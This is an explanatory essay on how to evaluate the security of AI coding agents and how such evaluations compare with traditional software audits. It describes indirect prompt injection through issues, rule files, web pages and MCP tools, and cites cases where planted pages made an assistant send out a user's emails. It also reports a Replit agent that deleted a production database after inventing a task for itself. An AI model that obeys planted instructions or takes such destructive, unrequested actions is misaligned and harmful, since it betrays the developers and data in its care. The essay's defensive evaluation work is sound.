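# Independent security evaluations of AI coding agents: what they should contain and how they compare with traditional software security audits

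## How coding agents work and what a security claim about them says

An AI coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, run commands, call other software and change code with little supervision. Familiar examples include Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) counts them as a third generation of tools. The first, from about 2020, completed lines of code as a developer typed. The second answered questions in a chat window, and the developer had to copy the answers into files. The current tools work directly on the machine, often with the developer's own credentials.

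Before giving a coding agent access to its code, a company has to decide what evidence of security to ask for. The vendor can usually offer something, such as a documentation page, a certificate, a test score or a consultant's report. Most of these cover only a small part of the agent's security, and the company needs some knowledge of how the product works internally to tell which part.

### One task from start to finish

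Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a bug that a customer has described in an issue, a public note attached to the project's repository. The program around the model, known as the harness, sends the model a prompt containing the developer's request, a list of available tools, standing instructions and a description of the machine. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in OpenAI's product, the model then either writes a final answer or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user.

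The first call fetches the issue. The next few search the repository and open the files that look relevant. The model then requests a run of the test suite, and the harness runs it and appends the errors. The model edits two files, requests the tests again and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes, which a colleague can review. A single turn can include hundreds of such calls, according to Bolin.

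In a coding agent, the model only chooses the next step. The harness supplies file access, command execution, permission checks, memory and the loop that repeatedly calls the model. Anthropic, for example, calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. The same model can run in several harnesses, so a model's test score does not apply to every product built on it.

Some of the tools come with the harness. Others come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside data and software. An MCP server, often written by a third party, might give the agent access to an issue tracker or a database. Anthropic reviews such connectors before listing them in its directory, but states that it does not security-audit any MCP server. Bolin says that the sandbox OpenAI's Codex describes to its model covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides,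 and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails. The claim "Codex runs in a sandbox" therefore applies to only one part of what a customer may have installed.

Permission rules determine which actions a coding agent can take without a person's approval. In Claude Code's manual mode, the developer must approve file edits and most commands before the harness carries them out. In auto mode, a second model reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, current versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode by default, so an evaluation of manual mode covers a setting that new users no longer get by default. NVIDIA's red team also warns, in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, that developers who must approve everything get used to approving without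 looking.

In manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools write outside the project folder, but Anthropic explains that a command the developer has approved can still write anywhere the developer's account can. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, *How we approach security*, described writes as "strictly confined to the project scope" and called this a clear security boundary. Whether the product changed or only its description, a buyer relying on the earlier wording would expect a stricter limit than the current documentation describes.

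The operating system enforces a sandbox, so its limits also apply to any further program that a command starts, which the harness alone cannot inspect. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues for limiting file and network access together, because a compromised agent could still do damage if only one were limited. Defaults differ between products and change over time. OpenAI has documented that Codex, when run locally, has no network access by default and can write only in the active workspace, though users can loosen both limits.

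An agent's access also depends on credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that let it reach other systems. Developers' machines tend to hold many of them, and NVIDIA points out that sandboxed programs often inherit them whether or not the task needs them. Cloud versions can handle credentials more safely. OpenAI removes the secrets that a customer has configured for a Codex cloud environment before the agent starts work. Anthropic keeps GitHub credentials outside the cloud session's virtual machine, where a proxy attaches them to outgoing requests. Local versions handle credentials differently, so a buyer who installs one can't rely on a description of the cloud version.

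### Instructions that arrive as data

The customer's issue in the example above is text from a stranger. Suppose that, below the bug description, it tells the agent to send a file somewhere. The harness appends the issue to the prompt like any other tool output, and the model may follow the instruction. This is indirect prompt injection. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, also calls it agent hijacking and names emails, websites and code repositories as places where the planted text can sit. The attacker only needs a way to write something the agent will read, not an account on the company's systems.

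The underlying weakness is older than language models. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares it to the last century's telephone network, which carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller who made the right sounds could operate the switch. Engineers fixed this in the 1980s with Signaling System 7, which gave the control signals their own channel. Databases had a similar problem in SQL injection, where text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Parameterised queries fix this by letting the programmer mark which part is data, which the database engine then never executes.

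Nobody has found an equivalent of the parameterised query for language models. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and both the developer's request and the stranger's issue are part of that text. Codex gives every item in its initial prompt a role, with system, developer and user messages ranked in that order of priority, but the role only indicates how much weight the content should have. David C says that training a model to favour instructions over data and marking data as data both overlay a distinction on a technology that does not inherently make it. Such methods can make an attack less likely to work, but they cannot rule it out as a parameterised query does.

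The loop makes this somewhat worse because each new prompt in Codex contains the whole of the previous one. A planted sentence that the agent reads at its second step is still in the prompt at its fortieth, unless the harness has shortened the conversation in between. The developer may also see little of what happens during the loop. Ahmad, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) stress that users tend to look only at an agent's final response, which gives an attacker an opportunity to hide what happened in earlier steps.

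David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, though he is judging current models and calls the search for defences a vibrant area of research. His practical advice holds up even if he is too pessimistic. He advises designers to treat the model as a deputy that outsiders can always confuse, and to limit what it can do with safeguards that do not depend on a model. He also tells buyers to be wary of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection. A maker's claim would be more believable if it included how often attacks succeed, what kind of attacker the testers assumed, and what a hijacked agent could reach.

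### Two questions inside the word "secure"

Everything so far concerns whether an outsider can make the agent act against its user. A buyer who asks whether an agent is secure may instead mean whether the code it writes is safe to run. Vendors' documents do not always make clear which of the two they mean. NVIDIA's guidance expressly excludes the risks of inaccurate or manipulated output and treats them as the user's responsibility. Anthropic's *How we approach security* likewise makes the user responsible for reviewing proposed code before approving it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, lists buggy code and the theft of sensitive data as separate failures that a developer has to prevent.

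Evidence that a coding agent is safe to run is not evidence that it writes secure code, or vice versa. An agent in a sandbox with no network access or credentials can still write a login page that lets anyone in, even if no attacker is involved. An agent whose code passes every review may still follow an instruction in an issue and send the company's credentials to whoever wrote it.

Testing whether an agent can be hijacked differs from testing whether it writes secure code. In the experiments CAISI describes in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, testers give an agent a legitimate task and plant an attacker's instructions where it will encounter them. They count the agent as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task, and the score doesn't measure how well it did the legitimate one. To evaluate the code an agent writes, testers give it programming tasks and look for security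 flaws in the results, usually with no attacker involved.

Hijacking and insecure code overlap when an attacker hijacks an agent to make it write insecure code. Maloyan and Namiot list backdoors and deliberately vulnerable code among attackers' goals. The damage then looks like an ordinary mistake in a pull request. A test of code quality on honest inputs would miss it, since the agent may write sound code until somebody plants an instruction. Catching it requires a hijacking test in which the attacker's goal is insecure code.

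### Who ran the test, and what they could see

It also matters who produced the evidence. In a vendor-run evaluation, the agent's maker designs, runs and reports the test. In a commissioned evaluation, the vendor chooses or pays an outside body to run it. An evaluation is independent, as the term is used here, only if the vendor neither chose nor paid the evaluator and cannot veto the report. People use "third-party" for both commissioned and independent evaluations, so a buyer can't tell from that label which kind they have.

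Anthropic's announcement of its sandbox reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Outsiders cannot recompute this typical vendor-run figure, and it measures interruptions, so it could be just as high if the sandbox leaked. Maloyan and Namiot are similarly cautious about the share of injections that Anthropic reported one of its models blocked on an internal benchmark. They expect independent testing to give a lower share, although they ran no tests of their own.

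This conflict of interest can arise without bad faith. Brundage and colleagues describe it as structural because the company that wants to ship a product also decides whether it is ready, and its safety staff come under pressure to narrow the scope of a review or sign off early. Hiring an outside body helps only partly because, as they observe, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial ties and to work under standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a friendly auditor.

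Developers also see value in outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, writes that such assessment can confirm safety claims and add independence of method "in appropriate contexts", a phrase that leaves open who decides which contexts are appropriate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a government network of nine countries and the European Union, goes further and calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption.

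CAISI's hijacking experiments were close to fully independent. CAISI, a government body, extended an open-source test framework, wrote its own scenarios and published the results. The agents worked in simulated office, travel, chat and banking settings, so the results do not show how secure any coding product is. Public bodies also work with the companies, however. The paper by Ahmad and colleagues on concealed injections has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. Company involvement is no reason to discard the paper and may well have improved it, but it means the paper is not a government's independent finding about those companies.

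Independent evaluators often have less access to the system they are assessing. Brundage and colleagues write that companies have the inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outsiders without conflicts of interest often cannot see enough to assess the risk. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is an example. OpenAI publishes the source code of the command-line harness, so anyone can inspect it, but the model runs on OpenAI's servers, which also control the content of the system message at the top of the prompt. An outsider can attack the finished product and demonstrate that an attack works. If no attack works, it is harder for the outsider to tell whether the defence is sound or they tried too few attacks. They also cannot easily know whether the part on the server has changed since the test. Internal test records and logs would help with both problems. Brundage and colleagues propose four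 levels of assurance, based largely on how much an auditor must take on trust, and place the best current practice at the lowest level.

It also matters whether the evaluator sells a remedy. A security firm that reports a hole in coding agents and sells a filter that closes it has a reason to pick the most alarming attack and describe it as common. Vendors are in a similar position when they publish a number to launch a feature, as Anthropic did with the 84%. Some of the people arguing for more auditing also work at organisations that test or insure AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. A flaw that others can reproduce is real whoever found it. Commercial interest matters much more for claims about how frequent or severe a problem is, because those results depend on which cases the evaluator counted.

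## What a traditional security audit delivers

A buyer who asks the maker of a coding agent for evidence of its security will often get a kind of document that predates coding agents. At least five such products are called "audits": a source-code review, a penetration test, a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a Common Criteria certificate. One audit might involve a programmer reading the product's code for three weeks, and another an accountant checking that former employees lose their passwords. Neither auditor would notice the problems the other is looking for. The vendor normally chooses and pays the auditor in all five cases, so these evaluations are commissioned rather than independent.

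### Five products with one name

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes three ways of assessing security. Testing means running a system under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. Examination means reading documents, settings and logs, and interviewing means asking the staff. Most of the guide concerns networks, but the distinction applies just as well to other software. The guide recommends combining methods, because tests are less likely than examinations to find weak policies and settings, and documents mostly show how people intended the system to work.

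In a source-code review, specialists read the program's code, usually with the help of automated analysis tools, and look for mistakes that an attacker could use. They can find flaws that an outside test would probably never trigger, such as a check that fails only for one unusual file name. The client receives a list of findings and sometimes publishes it. The reviewers do not claim to have found every flaw. They cannot vouch for how a customer has set up the product, and they usually cannot confirm that the vendor built the shipped product from the code they read.

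A penetration tester attacks the running system as a real attacker would. The client and testers first agree in writing which systems the testers may attack, which are off limits and what methods they may use. The testers then gather information, try to break in, and use whatever access they gain to look further. Scarfone and colleagues explain that most such tests involve looking for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any one of them would. A penetration tester confirms a weakness by exploiting it, whereas an automated scanner only flags possible weaknesses. The client gets a report of the vulnerabilities with a risk rating and advice on fixing them. If the testers fail to get in, that shows only that they failed within the agreed time and rules, which don't bind real attackers.

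An accountant signs a SOC 2 report, under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The vendor describes its system and its controls (procedures such as a quarterly check of who has access to what), and the accountant gives an opinion on them. A Type I report covers whether the controls were well designed on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period and, according to the Journal of Accountancy, describes the accountant's tests and their results. KPMG, which sells these examinations, says the report also highlights deviations, cases where a control departed from its intended design. The period can be short; the Type II report for QuesTek Innovations (2025), an engineering-software company, covers three months, from November 27, 2023 to February 26, 2024.

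Vendors usually share SOC 2 reports only with customers, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has published one on its website. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers the platform on which METR runs its evaluations, as it stood on August 1, 2025. The auditor, Insight Assurance, signed the report on December 16. METR itself wrote the system description, stated the controls and selected the criteria. It chose only security from a list that also includes availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The audit excludes METR's developer sandboxes and the controls of Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform.

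The opinion is also conditional. Insight Assurance found the controls suitably designed to give "reasonable assurance" that METR would keep its security commitments, if the controls operated effectively and if Amazon applied the controls that METR's design assumes. A Type II report would cover whether METR's staff followed the procedures in practice. The auditor also warns that controls may become inadequate as conditions change, and restricts the report to readers who understand its limits, such as METR's business partners and regulators. These limits are normal and don't reflect badly on METR, but they make the opinion much narrower than what most people would understand by "METR passed a security audit".

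ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for how an organisation manages information security, including how it identifies risks, assigns responsibility and reviews its own measures. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, leaves certification to outside bodies, which do the audits. A national accreditation body may check the certifier, which adds another level of confidence according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. A separate ISO standard sets rules for certifiers on audit time, surveillance after the certificate is issued, and suspending or withdrawing it (ISO, 2024). The buyer typically sees a certificate of a page or two that names the organisation and the scope. A certified company has a working process for managing risk, but its product may still have many vulnerabilities, and a buyer needs a different document to learn about them.

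The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) apply to a product. The vendor writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats it should resist, the conditions it will run under and the security functions it claims to have. A licensed laboratory checks the product against that target, and a national body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, issues the certificate. The public can usually read both the security target and a report on the evaluation. The assurance level, a number from 1 to 7, measures how deeply the laboratory examined the product, though buyers tend to misread it as a measure of how secure the product is. The certificate covers one version in one configuration. If the vendor assumes in the security target that nobody hostile can reach the machine, the laboratory evaluates the product on that assumption.

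### Inside a code-audit report

Of the five, a published code-audit report gives an outsider the most to check. Firms such as Trail of Bits, NCC Group and Cure53 publish many of these reports, which follow a similar structure. A hypothetical review of a coding agent's harness by such a firm illustrates what each part is for.

The report opens with the scope, which lists the parts of the code that the firm reviewed and a commit hash. The hash is a string of characters that identifies the exact version of the code, and any change to the code produces a different hash. If the source is public, anyone can download the same code the firm reviewed. Without the hash, the vendor could dismiss any unwelcome finding by saying it concerned an older version, and outsiders could not check whether that was true.

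The report then gives the effort, usually in person-weeks, and describes the method, including which parts the reviewers read by hand and which tools they ran with what settings. An outsider can rerun the tools but has to trust the reported hours. The hours are still useful, because two person-weeks on a large program means that the reviewers skimmed most of it. A good report also lists what the reviewers did not get to, such as the code that connects to MCP servers or the Windows version of the sandbox. Otherwise a reader would take the absence of findings there as a sign that those parts are secure.

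Suppose the reviewers find that a link placed inside the project folder can make the agent's file tool write outside it. The report rates the finding's severity, identifies the lines of code responsible, explains what an attacker could gain and lists the steps to reproduce it. Someone outside the firm can follow those steps on the same commit and check whether a file appears outside the folder. If one does, the finding is confirmed, regardless of the firm's reputation or who paid it.

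After the vendor has changed the code, the firm checks the new version and marks each finding as fixed, partly fixed or open. Scarfone and colleagues say that testers can verify a fix only by repeating the original test exactly. They also describe a cheaper alternative, in which the responsible staff sign a document describing their changes, but warn that skipping technical verification carries risks. The fixed version's commit hash is far more useful to an outside reader than a signature, because the reader can run the same steps on both versions and check whether the flaw is gone.

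An outside reader can confirm each reported flaw by following the steps to reproduce it, but can check almost nothing about the code where the reviewers found no flaws. The report contains no comparable proof that any part of the code is sound, so the reader has to rely on the reviewers' effort and method and the firm's reputation.

Many public accounts of audits contain much less. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, a Trail of Bits blog post, describes work the firm did for Perplexity in 2025, before the launch of Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant. The testers first mapped how data could move between the user's machine and Perplexity's servers. They then built several web pages that made the assistant send the user's private emails to an outside server when the user asked for a summary of the page. The result is serious, and the post is unusually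 specific about how the attacks worked. But it omits the version tested, the staff effort and how many attempts succeeded, reporting only that the assistant would "often" comply. It refers readers to Perplexity's own publications for the fixes, so they can't tell from the post whether the attacks that worked in April 2025 still work.

### How far ordinary audits can be trusted

Even with ordinary software, an audit's findings depend on who performs it. Penetration testers check a system against databases of known flaws and their own knowledge. Scarfone and colleagues observe that manual work can uncover new or obscure flaws that scanners miss, though far more slowly. Two competent teams with the same code and budget can therefore return different lists, and the overlap can be used to estimate the total number of flaws. If one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10 and 4 appear on both lists,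 the standard estimate is about 30 in total, of which the teams have found 18. This estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Some are much harder to find than others, so the real number is probably higher.

The client can also distort the result unintentionally, because administrators who know an assessment is coming sometimes tighten their settings and change them back afterwards. Scarfone and colleagues list this as a common problem with assessments and suggest unannounced tests as a remedy.

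Severity ratings are less objective than they look. The most common rating system is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each vulnerability from 0 to 10. NIST's public database applies it to vulnerabilities that have a CVE, an identifier for one vulnerability in one product. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attack works over a network and whether a user has to do something first. The answers often require judgement, and a formula then converts them into a score.

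The bug report from the previous section is difficult to score. A stranger plants instructions in an issue, a developer asks the agent to fix the issue, and the agent gives the stranger full control of the machine. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, the score depends partly on whether a user had to do something first. One analyst says no, because the developer only used the product normally, and the score can come to 9.8, which is "critical". Another says yes, because nothing would have happened without the developer's request, and the score drops to 8.8, which is "high". If the second analyst also thinks the attack is hard to carry out because it only works some of the time, the score is 7.5, which is still "high". Neither analyst has made a mistake, but a company that patches critical flaws within a day and high ones within a month would allow itself a day on the first score and a month on either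 of the others.

The doubts about SOC 2 concern incentives more than method, because an auditor who asks too many questions may not be rehired the next year. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a security executive who has written about such certifications for years, points out that vendors choose the scope and the auditor, that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. He thinks AIUC-1, a newer certificate for AI agents, inherits the same problem.

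A recent dispute over Delve, a startup selling automated compliance services, shows what worries buyers. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* describes an anonymous writer's allegations that Delve produced identical audit reports and fabricated evidence of security controls. Delve disputes the allegations, which remain unproven, and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, says such practices are probably not the norm but that there is no way to tell how widespread they are. That uncertainty is the more lasting problem, since a customer who receives a SOC 2 report usually cannot repeat the auditor's work. Reproducible findings from a code audit would be much harder to fake.

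### What changes when the product is an agent

A code audit relies on assumptions that software engineers rarely need to state. The product stays the same during testing and for long enough afterwards for the result to be useful. A flaw appears every time somebody follows the same steps, and a patch removes it. Somebody has written down, or could write down, what the product is supposed to do. Scarfone and colleagues make these assumptions when they define testing as a comparison with expected behaviour, warn against assessing a system while somebody is changing its security, and ask for the exact test to be repeated after a fix.

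The model in a coding agent causes difficulties for a traditional audit, but the harness meets these conditions about as well as any other program. It has version numbers, and a patch can close a hole in its file checks or sandbox. An ordinary code review of the harness is therefore worth having, and a vendor's claim that AI is different is a weak excuse for refusing one.

A traditional security audit covers a version of the software that stays fixed, which is harder to establish for a coding agent. A commit hash identifies the harness of OpenAI's Codex, but not the model or the instructions that OpenAI's servers add to the prompt. A vendor can publish a dated model name, but customers have to take it on trust. Scarfone and colleagues think that an annual penetration test may be enough for an organisation's network, given the cost and risk. For an agent whose vendor can replace the model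 overnight, a year-old test may describe a different product. An auditor could exclude the model's supplier from the audit and disclose the exclusion, as Insight Assurance did with Amazon, but the audit would then omit the model, which decides what the agent does next.

A traditional audit typically reports flaws that can be reproduced. Attacks on AI coding agents are less consistent because language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same planted instruction may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Older software can have intermittent flaws too. Scarfone and colleagues list race conditions, which an attacker can use only by acting at the right moment, but a reviewer can usually point to the lines of code that cause the problem and show that a change removes it. With a model, the tester can only count how often the attack works.

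If an attack succeeds on 5% of attempts, a tester who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it work (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times). After 20 failures in a row, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 consecutive failures, assuming that the attempts are independent and the model does not change between them. A report that an attack was or was not reproduced is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. A 5% success rate does not make an attack safe to ignore if the attacker can plant the same text in a thousand repositories.

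In older attacks, the dangerous input tends to have a form that testers can describe. A buffer overflow needs input longer than the program allows for, and SQL injection needs a database command. A reviewer can check whether the program handles that form correctly in every case. An attack on an agent is written in ordinary language, so the same request can be phrased in endless ways, and testers can't tell in advance which differences matter. In the Comet audit, one attack failed once the testers tidied up its wording, because the assistant then recognised the message as fraudulent and ignored it.

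This undermines the retest in particular. Suppose a vendor trains its model to refuse the exact text in an audit report. The auditor repeats the original test exactly, as Scarfone and colleagues require, and the attack fails every time. The flaw is then fixed by the traditional standard, even though a slightly reworded attack may still work as well as before. A useful retest needs new attacks of the same kind that the vendor has not seen, so it can't be an exact repeat.

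A traditional audit can lead to a patch that closes the hole, but training only makes a model less likely to follow planted instructions, so "fixed" is the wrong label. An auditor can instead report how often an attack succeeded before and after the change, for example on 40 of 100 attempts before and 3 of 100 after. The vendor may do better by changing something outside the model, such as the agent's credentials or network access, and an auditor can verify such a change with traditional methods. Trail of Bits similarly advises companies that build agents to restrict each one to the permissions its core function needs, then audit what it can actually reach.

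**A specification to test against.** Nobody can write out in advance the right response to every instruction a coding agent might find in a stranger's text. A rule to obey the user and ignore strangers is too simple, because a developer who asks an agent to fix the bug in a customer's issue wants it to follow some of what the customer wrote, such as the steps to reproduce the bug. Whether "run this command to see the error" is a helpful detail or an attack depends on what the command does, and sometimes on facts about the project that the issue does not contain.

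Testers can get around this by specifying bad outcomes instead of correct behaviour. All the attacks in the Comet audit aimed to get the user's emails to an outside server, which is clearly a bad outcome even without a full specification of the browser assistant. For a coding agent, bad outcomes might include a password leaving the machine or a file outside the project being changed without the developer's request. Somebody still has to write the list, and a hobbyist working on a game will need a different one from a bank whose agent can reach the payment system.

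## Threat models for coding agents

A threat model sets out what the owner of a coding agent wants to protect, who might attack it, which entry points they could use, and which dangers the owner has decided to leave out. A hobbyist and a bank need different threat models because they have different things to lose and different attackers. Without a threat model, a test result is hard to use, because "no attack succeeded" could mean that the testers tried everything a stranger on the internet can do, or that they assumed no stranger could reach the agent.

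### What a threat model has to list

The assets in a threat model are whatever the owner would mind losing. For a coding agent, they include the passwords and keys on the developer's machine, the machine itself, the source code, and the build pipeline, the automated system that tests code and turns it into a release. They also include the people who install that release, since one altered build of a popular library can reach all of them.

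Threat models are more useful when they describe attackers by what they can write to than by who they are. Maloyan and Namiot distinguish three levels of attacker. A content injector can post issues, pull requests, documentation and web pages. A tool publisher can also release an MCP server or an extension that developers install, and a network attacker can also tamper with traffic between the agent and its tools. Maloyan and Namiot assume that none of these attackers can change the agent's standing instructions, or reach the developer's machine except through the agent. Their model leaves out a colleague with ordinary access to the code and a stranger who has stolen that colleague's password. A large company would probably want to add both.

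An entry point is any place where an attacker's text can get into the prompt. Entry points include issues, the README files and code comments of dependencies (outside packages that a project uses), web pages the agent looks up, and the descriptions of MCP tools given to the model. They also include rule files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which a project uses to give agents standing instructions.

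Agents give some of the text they read more weight than the rest. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on agents that automatically review pull requests on GitHub. Text in a pull request's description reaches the model as ordinary user-level content, and the paper notes that the best models increasingly resist instructions planted there. A rule file added in the same pull request can reach the model as instructions from the project's owner, even though nobody has accepted the change yet. A threat model that lists only "pull requests" would combine two entry points that need separate tests.

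A trust boundary is a line where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different amounts of trust, and where they should be checked. Maloyan and Namiot name four, which separate the user's instructions from outside content, the agent from its tools, one tool from another, and past sessions from the current one. These four boundaries suit an agent on a laptop, but in a build pipeline the agent also has to be kept away from credentials stored in the same environment, and later steps may act on its output.

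Isbarov and colleagues measured how much these extra boundaries matter. They tried 69 attack routes on real GitHub machines, where 14 worked, and then ran the same routes through three simulators that researchers use to test agents. AgentDojo predicted only 4 of the 14 successes, and it predicted success for 8 routes that failed on the real machines. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted none of the 14. None of the simulators reproduces the files, stored credentials and network limits of a GitHub machine, and Isbarov and colleagues stress that they weren't designed to.

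The threat model also has to define a breach. A vendor might count only passwords that leave the machine, while a tester might count every time a hijacked agent tries to send one to a stranger. Adding a firewall that blocks these attempts could bring the vendor's count to zero without changing the tester's, so two honest reports on the same product could disagree.

### Three published catalogues

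Few buyers will write a threat model from scratch, and several groups have published lists they can start from. Maloyan and Namiot reviewed 78 studies and classified attacks by how the instructions arrive, what form they take, and how the attack spreads. The instructions can be typed in directly, planted in outside content, or sent through the protocol that connects the tools. They can take the form of plain text, the meaning of a piece of code, or an image or sound. The attack may work once, persist into later sessions, or copy itself into other repositories.

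A buyer can use these dimensions to see how narrow a vendor's test was. If every test case was plain text on a web page that either worked once or failed, the test left most of the grid empty. The grid covers only attacks, however, so it leaves out insecure code that an agent writes in response to an honest request.

The review's numbers need more caution than its categories. Maloyan and Namiot count 42 attack techniques and 18 defences in their abstract, but 31 and 12 in their introduction. The abstract says that adaptive attacks, which an attacker tunes against a specific defence, succeed more than 85% of the time. Their table of six defences gives rates from 78% to 93%, only three of them above 85%. Elsewhere they put the rate above 90% for all 12 defences, but only two of the six in the table reach that level. They also claim that 73% of tested platforms fail to enforce at least one of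 their four boundaries, but their comparison covers five platforms, and 73% of five is not a whole number.

Despite these discrepancies, even the lowest rate under adaptive attack is far higher than the rates first reported for the same six defences, which were all below 12%. All six, however, are filters that try to recognise planted instructions, so the table doesn't show how well a sandbox or a restricted credential would hold up. All of its figures come from other people's papers.

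A broader catalogue comes from a whitepaper that extends the AIUC-1 certification standard to coding agents. Lovable, whose coding agent builds whole applications for people who may not be programmers, wrote it with the company behind the standard. The whitepaper lists 75 risks in 13 categories and seven domains. Lovable's *Setting the standard for agentic development* (2026) explains that the standard was extended because a chatbot produces text for a person to read, while a coding agent produces source code, database designs and running applications that handle real users' data. The catalogue therefore treats insecure code as a risk in its own right, which Maloyan and Namiot's grid does not.

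Cursor, another vendor, says the coding requirements cover areas including the protection of secrets, secure code generation and MCP security. Lovable (2026) adds human oversight and enterprise governance. This broad list is useful for questioning a vendor, but a risk such as "the agent leaks a secret" can be tested only once someone specifies who is trying to get the secret and what they can write to. The standard has 51 requirements, while the whitepaper lists 75 risks. One requirement can cover several risks, but a buyer should ask which requirements cover which risks, particularly because Lovable helped write the catalogue and then sought certification under the standard.

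The best-known list comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that has long published rankings of common weaknesses in web applications. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 experts with helping to develop its top ten risks for AI agents. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, defines each of them:

- **Agent goal hijack:** planted text changes what the agent is trying to do.
- **Tool misuse:** the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way.
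- **Identity and privilege abuse:** the agent inherits more authority than it should have.
- **Supply chain vulnerabilities:** a tool or other outside component contains something malicious.
- **Unexpected code execution:** the agent writes or runs unsafe code.
- **Memory and context poisoning:** false information persists into later tasks.
- **Insecure communication between agents:** somebody forges or alters the messages.
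- **Cascading failures:** one error spreads through connected agents.
- **Exploitation of human trust:** a confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful.
- **Rogue agents:** an agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own.

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that "these are not theoretical risks", but they name a specific incident or exploit for only six of the ten risks. They name none for forged messages between agents or for cascading failures. These two risks may also matter less to someone running a single coding agent.

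OWASP's list includes harm without an outside attacker. Sotiropoulos's example of a rogue agent is one at Replit, a coding platform, that deleted a production database after inventing a maintenance task for itself. A threat model that covers only text planted by outsiders would miss this. The list has no separate entry for insecure code that the agent gives a developer. OWASP announced another guide for that, with Lovable leading the contributions.

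The ten entries also overlap. A single attack can begin with goal hijack, involve tool misuse and end in unexpected code execution, and so fall under three entries. A buyer therefore learns very little from the claim "We address eight of the OWASP ten". OWASP's longer taxonomy of threats and its threat-modelling guide are probably better starting points for an evaluator.

### An agent that sorts public issues

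An open-source project might use an agent to label each new issue as a bug, a question or a feature request. The agent runs on GitHub Actions, a service that starts a project's scripts when something happens in its repository. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a script of this kind, simplified from one in OpenAI's Codex repository. The script puts the issue's title and text into the agent's prompt, the agent returns a list of labels, and a later step applies them.

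Anyone with a GitHub account can write to this agent's input by opening an issue, or by commenting if the agent also reads comments. Only the maintainers can write the script and the agent's instructions. The same is true of rule files if the agent loads them from the main branch and not from a pull request. Wang and colleagues point out that a stranger's text can do harm by steering the agent into misusing its own tools, or by affecting the list of labels, which the later step trusts because it came from the project's own agent.

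The agent may hold a GitHub token, a key for the model and keys for any MCP servers. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an ordinary Actions run shares one trust domain, so a hijacked agent could reach all of these credentials. An agent that labels issues, though, needs only to read them and propose labels.

Wang and colleagues scanned 13,392 real workflows with AI steps and confirmed 496 vulnerabilities as exploitable under their threat model, so at most about 4% of the workflows had one. They also found that only 21 of 1,033 reusable actions (2%) had an explicit check on who may start them. The 1,033 include 301 actions that did not use a language model, but even if all 21 were among the 292 actions they considered relevant to these attacks, the share would be only 7%.

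GitHub offers a more restricted way to run such agents, called Agentic Workflows, and publishes its threat model. GitHub assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, so it puts most of the controls outside the AI model. *Security Architecture* excludes attacks on the hardware and leaks through side channels (indirect signals such as timing), and treats the configuration and tokens that the customer supplies as trusted. The table applies the main controls to the labelling agent and gives the claim that each would support if it works as GitHub describes.

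| Control | Boundary | Claim it can support | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on authors | Public text and the prompt | Text from authors below a chosen trust level does not reach the model through GitHub's tools | An accepted author can plant instructions |
| Read-only permissions | Agent and repository | The agent cannot change the repository directly | It can read everything its token covers |
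| Keys in separate containers | Agent and credentials | A hijacked agent cannot read the model or MCP keys | It can still use the services behind them |
| Firewall | Agent and internet | The agent can contact only listed addresses | Data can leave through a listed address |
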